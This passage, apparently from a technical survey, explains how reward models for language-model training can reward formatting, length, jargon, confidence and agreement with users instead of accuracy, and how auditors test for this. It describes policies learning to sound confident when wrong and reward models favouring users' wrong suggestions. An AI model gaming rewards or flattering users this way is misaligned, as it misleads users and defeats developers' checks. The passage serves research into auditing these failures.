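All three rewards have the same training loss, so checking these labels cannot tell them apart, but they lead to very different policies. With the penalty constant $\beta$ at 0.25, a reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. The accuracy reward favours the right answer by this much, while the formatting reward favours the wrong one.

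The reward that training produces depends partly on which features are easiest for the model to detect. In a simple linear model with both weights starting at zero, each feature's share of the gap is proportional to the square of its strength in the input. If the formatting signal is twice as strong as the accuracy signal, formatting ends up with 1.6 of the 2 points and accuracy with 0.4, so the wrong, formatted answer wins 77% of the time. Real reward models are far more complicated, but they also start with some features much easier to detect than others. A list is easy to detect, for example, while detecting accuracy may require knowing the facts.

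### Separating the features with rewritten responses

Researchers can find out which features a reward model responds to by writing counterfactual pairs, each made up of two responses that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test four reward models based on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. All four were trained on Skywork, the same collection of about 80,000 preference labels.

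The researchers tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each test, they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, instead of using the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because doing so required technical knowledge.

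Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. People mildly disliked these features when they saw them in isolation. On average, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference, compared with +0.36 with the preference of a strong reward model.

Both correlations come from the same rewritten pairs, so the comparison is fair. For lists, the reward models preferred the more structured version in these pairs 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The models and people disagreed in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any of the five features. In a sample of the training data, the structured response had won only 65.5% of the time against an unstructured one. The gap between 65.5% and 89.5% does not establish that the reward models exaggerate a preference in their labels, because the responses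 in the training pairs also differed in many other ways.

Jargon is a better example of a mismatch. In the training sample, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time, so a label audit would have found only a slight preference for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, people chose the version with more jargon about 21% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. The models also scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.

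With 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 40% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The tests used single questions in English, and the rewrites may not resemble the way these features occur in ordinary text. The appendix prints the same instruction for removing list structure as for removing flattery. This could be a printing error, but if the researchers used that instruction to make the list pairs, those pairs didn't properly isolate list structure.

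The human majorities were also unreliable for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people choosing between two responses at random would average 75% on this measure. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so much of the models' disagreement with individual majorities on those features may be noise. The overall difference in how often people and models chose the longer answer is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the majority being right about each pair. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on that feature more than half the time.

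The researchers also partly repaired the models. They took rejected responses from the training data, added one of the features to each, and trained the reward models to prefer the originally chosen responses over these altered ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement clearly fell for jargon and vagueness but rose slightly for lists and flattery. Corrections can overshoot in this way, and some reward models came to penalize length after developers cleaned their data. Counterfactual pairs also test only the features someone thought to include, so an audit for jargon won't reveal a gender bias, even one that researchers injected on purpose.

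A label audit can also raise false alarms, because a model may ignore a pattern in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither. The word "never", for example, was much more common in contradictions. They tested whether the classifiers relied on such patterns by removing each one from a sentence while keeping its meaning, and checking whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on only six, although both had learned from the same data. RoBERTa, for instance, didn't use the patterns associated with contradiction. These models are classifiers, not reward models, but the result is a reason not to assume that every bias in a set of labels is also a bias in the reward.

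### Could better data or higher accuracy settle the question?

Real data sets are more varied than the accuracy-and-formatting example. They include some answers that are accurate and plain, and some that are wrong and formatted. If people choose the accurate, plain answer over the wrong, formatted one 88% of the time, then $a - f$ must also be 2, and the only solution puts all the weight on accuracy.

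How well this works depends on the number of such pairs. With ten, the estimate of $a - f$ would have a margin of error of about 1.9, which is almost as large as the estimate. With 100, the margin would be about 0.6. A label audit should therefore count the pairs in which two suspect features favour different responses. Real responses differ in many ways at once, and the data may include many pairs that separate length from accuracy but few that separate confidence from accuracy.

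In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how far the labels determine the reward. They built reward models from two language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, using the same labels and training settings. They then had the reward models score every word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

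The difference shrank during training on about 77,000 labels but didn't disappear. With a larger data set, about 100,000 labels removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma but didn't close the gap between either of them and a third model, Qwen. Another pair of reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000 labels, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model. One-word answers are an unusual test, and few preference labels are likely to bear on them. But policy optimization can also produce responses that few labels cover, and their scores may depend on what the original language model happened to learn.

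Asking people for their reasons can help as well. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices, with about 450 participants in each. After each choice, participants saw the preferences a model had inferred and could correct them. The corrections improved the model's predictions of later choices, so they contained information that the choices alone did not.

A reward model can predict new labels well without having learned the right thing. Developers usually test its predictions on held-out labels, which they set aside before training. If the held-out pairs have the same pattern as the training pairs, all three rewards in the table get the same score. Even if accuracy and formatting favored different responses in 5% of the held-out pairs, the reward for accuracy would match 88% of the labels and the reward for formatting would match 84%. A developer could easily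 mistake that difference for an ordinary gap in quality between two models, when one of them doesn't reward accuracy at all.

The repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues shows that standard tests can miss this kind of change. It cut the reward models' preference for jargon by about 26 percentage points and for vagueness by about 30, while their average scores on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, barely changed. A high score on such a test is good evidence that a reward model handles pairs like those in the test, but testing for a specific feature requires pairs that isolate it.

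A reward model can also be better than its labels, because it learns from all of them together and can average out mistakes. In the accuracy-and-formatting example, randomly reversing 10% of the labels would shrink the reward gap from 2 to about 1.4, but the same response would still get the higher reward. Buyl and colleagues found some evidence of averaging in practice. On the Anthropic data, human labels went against a consensus of principles in 28.9% of cases, while three reward models did so in 21% to 23%. On the other data set, two reward models did slightly better than the human labels and one did worse.

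Training averages over many labels, so an auditor who finds scattered mistakes in them shouldn't conclude that the reward is equally bad. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all point the same way, like the 43 prompts that Lyu's model wrongly marked as requests for steps. If accuracy and formatting always occur together, averaging can't separate them either, because even a million perfect labels would fit a reward for either one.

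## Auditing a trained scalar reward model directly

An auditor with access to a reward model can test whether it rewards accuracy or formatting, which the labels alone may not show. The auditor has the model score a wrong answer in a neat list and a right answer in plain text, then compares the scores. Tests like this don't recover the judge's written reasons, but they can partly reconstruct what the reward model responds to.

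How much an auditor can reconstruct depends mostly on their access to the reward model. Some methods need only the model's scores, others need its weights, and one works only if the developer built it in before training.

| Method | Access the auditor needs | What it gives the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled response sets | Scores for text the auditor chooses | The effect of a suspected feature on the score |
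| Removing an internal direction | Internal activations | A test of whether a bias has a simple internal form, and sometimes a repair |
| Scoring every one-word answer | Scores and the model's vocabulary | The highest- and lowest-scoring words |
| Learned explanations | Scores for many rewritten responses | Candidate reasons that nobody listed in advance |
| Sparse-autoencoder reward model | Control over training | A score that is a sum of labelled features |
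| Splitting the score by component | The model's weights | The amount each part of the network adds to a score |

### Controlled response sets

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses an even simpler controlled test than the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word "AI" and one without, and the reward model scored the answer with the word higher 76.9% of the time. The implied reward of a policy trained with direct preference optimization was higher for the answer with the word in 74.4% of cases.

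In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built their tests from questions with known answers, so they didn't need people to judge which response was better. They tested five open reward models, four of them recent and one an older model built on the language model DeBERTa.

To test for a bias against uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. They then measured accuracy as how often a correct answer outscored an incorrect one. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

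The length test used grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, both averaging under 200 words, and then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words.

| Reward model | Short correct answer beats incorrect one | Long correct answer beats incorrect one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
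| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer. The four newer models did worse on the long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, but this overcorrected into a penalty on length. A mild penalty for padding is defensible, but this one was large enough that many wrong answers scored higher than right ones.

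Preferring direct answers is also reasonable when the answers are correct, but the reward models often scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one. When both answers to a maths question were wrong, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time. A policy trained on that reward would usually score higher by sounding sure, whether or not it was right.

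Fein and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, using only questions that a reward model already got right. They added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

These tests need only the model's scores, and they give clear results. But most of Fein and colleagues' tests used questions with checkable answers, and such tests are harder to build for advice to a grieving user.

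### Removing a direction from the activations

With access to the model's internals, an auditor can check whether a bias has a simple form inside the network. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, its activations, written $h$ here. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies along it:

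$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the final layer computes the score as $r = w \cdot h + b$, the new score is

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

Suppose a hedged answer measures 3 along this direction, a direct one measures −1, and the final layer gives the direction a weight of −0.5. The direction then lowers the hedged answer's score by 2 points relative to the direct answer's. Removing the direction eliminates that difference and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

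The repair worked well for hedging. The average accuracy lost to a hedge fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, an updated version of the standard test, stayed at 70.1%. The results for length varied by model. The AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while that of the Skywork model built on Llama rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%. Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, which is closer to how training uses them. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy on this task from 62.1% to 62.8%.

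The repair did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users. On maths questions, removing the agreement direction from the AllenAI model made it favour a user's wrong suggestion 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%. When the user was right and the model had been wrong, it favoured the user's correct suggestion in 27.6% of cases, down from 96.3%. The direction evidently carried useful information as well as the bias.

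Fein and colleagues found another bias that they expect to be hard to correct with this method. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They argue that style is too mixed up with content for one direction to capture it.

### Scoring every one-word answer

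An auditor can also search without a specific problem in mind. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the exhaustive search that was later used to study values inherited from pretraining. They gave ten open reward models the "greatest thing ever" question and had each model score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

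Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and mostly had fragments of computer code at the bottom, but its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals".

The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The site had collected 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items. "Black people" ranked about 200th based on the volunteers' choices, but 6,591st on average in the reward models. The site's users aren't a representative sample, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

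Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training data is responsible because terms for minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected responses. They couldn't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly. An auditor who also had the labels could use the results of testing the model to choose which terms to check, then count how often each appears in winning and losing responses.

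More common words also tended to score higher in the search. The researchers think this may come from the original language model, which learned to predict frequent words.

A low score for a group's name may not mean that the reward model treats the group as bad. In a search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" turned up whether the question asked for the greatest thing ever or the worst, so the model may be penalizing the word wherever it appears. The score also doesn't show that the model would penalize a paragraph about the group's history. Exhaustive search is impractical much beyond one token, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used the model's gradients to guide the search, which requires access to the weights. Many of the results were ungrammatical strings of words, emoji and code.

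### Explanations tested by rewriting

*RewardExplainer* describes a way to search for reasons in full-length responses. It trains a separate language model, the explainer, to say why a reward model scored one response above another:

1. GPT-4o writes sample explanations, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several reasons for each new pair, such as the use of ordered steps.
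3. Another model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites. A reason passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
5. The explainer trains on the results, using direct preference optimization to favour reasons that passed.

The researchers tested three explainers on each of three reward models, using 300 new pairs and three reasons per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the reasons passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without the extra training. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The reasons therefore contain real information, but more than half fail.

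The same explanations did much better on an easier test, in which a judge was given only the explanation and had to predict which response the reward model had scored higher. The judge was right 82% to 92% of the time. An explanation can enable a correct prediction by naming any feature that distinguishes the higher-scored response, even one that had no effect on the score. An auditor who sees only the prediction accuracy could easily mistake such a feature for a cause of the score.

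The method can also find biases that an auditor might not think to test for. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six suspicious features, including padding, repeating the user's details back to them, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". Fein and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered the score, but they tested other reward models and a vaguer phrase. A test for hedging may therefore give different results depending on the wording.

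To check whether the six features mattered, the researchers added them to losing responses and trained the reward model further on the altered data. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the biases. A second test, JudgeBiasBench, gives better evidence for the method, because the score there rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with the targeted data but only to 70.1% with ordinary data.

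### Reward models built from labelled features

A developer can also design the reward model so that its score comes apart into readable pieces. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to summarize labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of a Llama 3 model and used its features as the input to the reward. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The reward is

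$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the response and $w_i$ is a weight learned from ordinary preference labels. The weights are as easy to inspect as those in a rubric, a list of criteria that are scored separately and combined, but nobody chose the features in advance. GPT-4o named them afterwards by reading passages that activated them.

The sum is exact for every response, so a developer could log the active features throughout policy optimization and get close to a real record of each score. The feature labels are the weak point. Feature 60427, for example, has a positive weight and is labeled "Ethical considerations". One of the three passages printed to illustrate it is an instruction never to ask for sensitive information by email, but another is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor who trusted the label would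 think the model was rewarding ethics, when some of the reward may be for a polite closing line.

Zhang and colleagues tested one safety feature by multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores for safe responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores barely changed. Changing a weight only affects responses in which the feature is active, so the test mainly shows that the feature is active where it should be. The check is useful, but they report it for only one feature.

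The design didn't reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest score in the comparison. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a version, *SparseRM*, that leaves the language model unchanged and has less than 1% of the trainable parameters of the reward models they compared it with. They used an existing autoencoder to select 256 directions whose features were active at different rates in good and bad responses, then trained a small network to turn measurements along those directions into a score. But the network has a hidden layer, so the score is no longer a weighted sum of the measurements.

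Neither design helps an auditor who receives an ordinary reward model that is already trained. It is also unclear how much the features depend on details of the setup. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes trying to rebuild the autoencoder that Movva and colleagues used on preference data. The published features were difficult to reproduce, even after the researchers tried several response representations and settings.

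### Splitting a score among the network's parts

An ordinary reward model's score also splits into parts, although the parts don't come with names. Each layer of the network contains an attention component, which moves information between words, and a second component called an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the final layer converts that total into the score. The score is therefore a sum:

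$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_k w \cdot c_k + b$$

$h_0$ is the initial representation of the text and $c_k$ is the output of component $k$. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that calculates each term, a method called linear attribution. Nadaf applied it to two 32-layer reward models, ArmoRM and one from Skywork. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 response pairs in every category reported.

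Nadaf tested whether the components with the largest attributions, such as the last MLP, decide which response wins. He replaced a component's output for the preferred response with the same component's output for the other response and measured how much the score changed. If attribution identified causes, replacing the outputs of the largest contributors would change the score the most.

Components that contributed more to the score did not tend to change it more when their outputs were swapped. Across the 64 components, the average rank correlation between contribution and the effect of swapping was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In the Skywork helpfulness example, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the output of the first MLP, which wasn't among the top contributors, changed the score by 30.31 points.

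Nadaf argues that later components are redundant, so others compensate when one changes, while everything depends on the early layers. That can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component can compensate for it. More likely, the last MLP adds about the same amount to both responses' scores, so swapping its output for one response with its output for the other makes little difference. A component can therefore contribute a lot to a response's score without explaining why that response beat another.

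Nadaf ran the comparison on only one response pair per category, six in all, and the correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. These results show that attribution can mislead, but six cases are too few to show how often. Checking by intervention is also slow. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair on one high-end chip, while swapping all 64 components takes about 30 minutes. At that rate, checking one pair for each of the 965,442 prompts that Bai and colleagues added for policy optimization would take about 55 years on the same chip.

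The library can also search for directions that represent concepts, much as Fein and colleagues did for hedging. In the Skywork model, pushing the activations towards "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and pushing them towards "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Since confidence and hedging are roughly opposites, the directions probably also captured something else that the example texts had in common. An auditor should test a direction on new responses before assuming that it represents the concept it is named after.

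### Why a reconstruction is not a record

Most of these methods support claims such as "this reward model tends to score hedged answers lower", based on tests of inputs the auditor chose rather than the policy's own responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter.

They trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token in a response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident, and the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia fell. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. The training had shifted from one feature that the reward model overvalued to another. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had solved the problem.

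Lamparth and colleagues also prove that better scoring on a fixed set of test responses can't solve this problem. A repair that removes a bias, one that shifts it to another feature and one that overcorrects can all produce identical results on the test set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. The repairs differ in which new responses they encourage, and those may lie outside the set. To tell the repairs apart, the auditor can examine responses from a policy optimized against the repaired reward and measure other features as well as the repaired one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias was gone.

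An auditor may instead want to know why one response earned its score during training. Suppose a response in list form scored 2.1, and the developer saved both the response and the version of the reward model that scored it. The auditor rewrites the response as plain text and gets 1.6, then restores the list, adds a factual error and gets 0.9. Both format and accuracy evidently affect the score, but the size of each effect depends on how the auditor rewrote the response, and neither rewrite appeared in training. The experiment is useful because it shows what would have changed the score, but any explanation drawn from it is reconstructed afterwards.

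A record has to be made during the run. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging every response in full, along with each component of its reward and flags for notable behaviours, so that people can later ask new questions about an old run. If the only reward is the score from an ordinary scalar model, the log for this response would contain its text and the score of 2.1. An auditor could use that log to repeat the experiment if the reward model still exists, but it would not include a reason for the score.

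## Reward models that write a critique before they score

If a developer replaces the scalar model with a generative reward model, they can log a critique with each score. The model critiques every response it scores, including new ones from policy optimization that no judge has compared, so the critiques fill the largest gap in the audit trail.

Policy optimization still needs a score, or at least a preferred response, and developers have several ways to get one from a critique. The method determines how much of the process from response to reward an auditor can read in the critique.

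### Getting a number from a critique

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a school maths problem that can illustrate all the designs. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. One solution uses $8 as the price of the bundle and concludes that he saves $42. The bundle actually costs $16, so he saves $34. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a number, scored the wrong solution 0.999 out of 1. A generative verifier wrote out what each step should have been, found the mistake in the $8, and rejected the solution.

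That verifier ends its critique with a fixed question, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word:

$$r(x,y) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c)$$

Here $c$ is the critique. The $42 solution's score, averaged over several critiques, was 0.0015. The critique explains why the answer is wrong, but not why the score is 0.0015 instead of 0.05. The model computes that probability from its internal state, much as a scalar model computes its score. In 2022, Bai and colleagues obtained their labels in nearly the same way when their judge reasoned in writing, but they used the probabilities to train a scalar model.

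The critique can also include the score itself. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives the example "The score of this response is 3 out of 5". In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, a sample critique mentions a factual error and ends with "so overall reward is 0.3". Suppose the critique of the $42 solution ends with a score of 3 out of 10. A short program extracts the 3 and passes it on, so every step after the critique is visible. The critique may still not explain why one wrong price takes off seven points rather than five. Whole-number scores also tie often, and when two solutions both get 3, the policy learns nothing from the difference between them.

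In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) keep the numerical layer of an ordinary scalar model and apply it after the critique. For the $42 solution, such a model might write the same critique as before and then output −1.3, a number that doesn't appear in the text. Because the numerical layer also has access to the prompt and the response, the score may reflect the solution's tidy layout even if the critique discusses only prices. *MM-RLHF* (2025) does the same for models that handle images as well as text.

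A judge that compares two responses gives a verdict instead of a score. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert such verdicts into rewards by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. If the judge prefers the new response with probability $p$, its reward relative to the reference is the usual Bradley-Terry gap, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A developer can estimate $p$ by sampling many critiques and counting their verdicts. Suppose the reference solution has the correct answer, $34, and 2 of 32 critiques end with a verdict for the $42 solution. Then $p$ is 1/16 and the reward is −2.7. Against a much worse reference, the same solution might win 24 of the 32 verdicts and receive a reward of +1.1. The audit trail has to include the reference response because the critiques explain a comparison. A unanimous vote would produce an infinite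 reward, so the developer also needs a rule for limiting extreme values.

Some training methods use only the verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) have the policy write two new responses to each prompt, then show the pair to a judge in both orders. They discard the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. Otherwise they train the policy on the winner and loser with direct preference optimization, and the judge never produces a numerical reward.

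The table follows the $42 solution through the four designs. Only the first reward comes from an experiment.

| Source of the reward | Reward for the $42 solution | Last step that no text explains |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" after the critique | 0.0015 | How the critique leads to that probability |
| Score written in the critique | 3 out of 10 | Why the mistake costs that many points |
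| Numerical layer after the critique | −1.3 | How the prompt, response and critique combine into a score |
| Votes against a reference solution | −2.7 | Why each critique ends with its verdict |

The step from critique to score needs the least explanation when the model writes the score as text, and the most when a separate numerical layer produces it. With any design, the critique may not give the real reasons for the score. A model could mark a solution down for its length while its critique discusses prices, and detecting that takes separate tests.

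### From direct scoring to trained critics

Some early work removed the reward model without adding a critique. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had an off-the-shelf language model rate the policy's responses from 1 to 10 during training. They used the average rating, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each number:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

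If the model gives a 20% probability to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

Scoring responses directly with a language model was meant to avoid a reward model that goes stale as the policy changes. On a summarization task, annotators preferred the policy trained on these direct scores 60% of the time over one trained through a scalar reward model, when both used a judge of the same size. But the score depends only on the prompt and the response, and the language model gives no reason for it, so an auditor gains little.

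Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their verifier to write critiques. For grade-school maths, they had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write the examples and kept only critiques with the correct verdict. Many poor critiques still passed, because a guessed "Yes" or "No" is right half the time. The researchers therefore also showed Gemini a correct reference solution while it wrote, though the finished verifier doesn't need one. Using the verifier to choose among candidate solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

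Mahan and colleagues wanted a method that didn't require copying a stronger model. They had Llama 3.1 8B write reasoning about response pairs from UltraFeedback, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct verdicts. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 67.8% to 67.4%. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer reasoning that led to correct verdicts over reasoning that led to incorrect ones. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, about the same as a scalar model trained on the same data.

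In one of their examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge wrote a critique praising the longer list's detail, then chose that list. The trained judge wrote that the user had asked for two species, then chose the first response. The main attraction of such models is that an auditor can check a reason like this against the prompt in seconds.

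Training a judge on reasons written by another model can also make it worse. In a further experiment, Mahan and colleagues trained the judge on reasoning that a model had written after seeing the correct verdict. This judge did as well as their best model on new UltraFeedback pairs but worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect that the reasoning was too unlike what the judge would write on its own.

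Ankner and colleagues found a similar effect with their numerical layer. They had a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, write step-by-step feedback, and trained smaller Llama models to imitate it. The smaller models then wrote their own critiques of the training responses, and the numerical layer was trained on those. Training the layer on the large model's critiques instead lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 5.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The layer needs to be trained on the model's own critiques because those are the only critiques it receives when the model is in use.

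Reasons written by annotators can also serve as training examples, but they may need rewriting. *MM-RLHF* reports that annotators' concise notes didn't significantly improve the reward model when used directly, so the researchers trained on enhanced versions.

### Training on the verdict

Reinforcement learning on preference labels has since become the mainstream way to train generative reward models, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO:

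1. The model writes several critiques of the same pair, each ending in a verdict.
2. A critique earns 1 if its verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each critique's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes critiques with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

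In outcome-only training, only the verdict earns a reward. Suppose six of eight critiques reach the correct verdict. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct critique gets +0.58 and each incorrect one gets −1.73. Every token in a critique receives the same value. If a critique picks the right response but includes a false claim, training makes that claim more likely along with the rest of the critique.

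Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Models, all from 2025, rely primarily on such rewards. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles before its critique and can combine several critiques of the same response. RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Models reason at length before giving a verdict. J1, from the same year, also uses GRPO and encourages the judge to give the same verdict whichever response comes first.

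Raychev and colleagues tried a similar bonus for consistency and worked out that it had almost no effect in their setup. Whenever the bonus applied, it doubled the reward of every correct critique in the group, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 produce the same training step as rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. An auditor who read only the list of rewards would have thought the judge had trained for consistency.

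GRPO itself made a large difference. Raychev and colleagues tested several ways of training a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories that reasons before its verdict. The untrained judge was 60.0% accurate. Training on its own successful reasoning raised accuracy to 60.7%, copying a larger model's reasoning to 64.7%, and GRPO to 83.2%.

Some of the strongest systems of 2026 still train on the verdict but also reward parts of the critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the model's reasons match those of human annotators, so a correct verdict with none of the human reasons gets no reward. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and is unaffected by style, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of hard knowledge and reasoning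 problems. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses human critiques in training.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, train a model called STEP-GRM to compare responses on several criteria before it picks a winner. A second model, which doesn't see the final choice, checks the verdict on each criterion. They ran reinforcement learning on only 5,000 pairs, all of which the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This suits GRPO, because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward gives no training signal.

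Human critiques are expensive, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a separate scalar reward model to predict the reward a critique would get from comparison with a human one. An auditor who asks why the judge learned to write critiques in a certain way may therefore find that part of the answer is a score with no written reason behind it.

### Accuracy compared with scalar models

Whether generative models are more accurate than scalar ones depends on the benchmark. The table combines results from two comparisons published in 2026.

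| Model | Type and size | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2 | Scalar, 27B | – | 70.5 | 65.0 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| Reward Reasoning Model | Generative, 32B | – | 73.1 | 75.7 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| RM-R1 | Generative, 32B | – | 83.9 | 78.8 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3, trained on human reasons | Generative, 30B | – | 87.1 | 82.0 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
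| Skywork, Gemma 2 | Scalar, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| ArmoRM | Scalar, 8B | 90.4 | 67.7 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| J1 | Generative, 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| STEP-GRM | Generative, 8B | 87.2 | 75.7 | – | Chen and colleagues |

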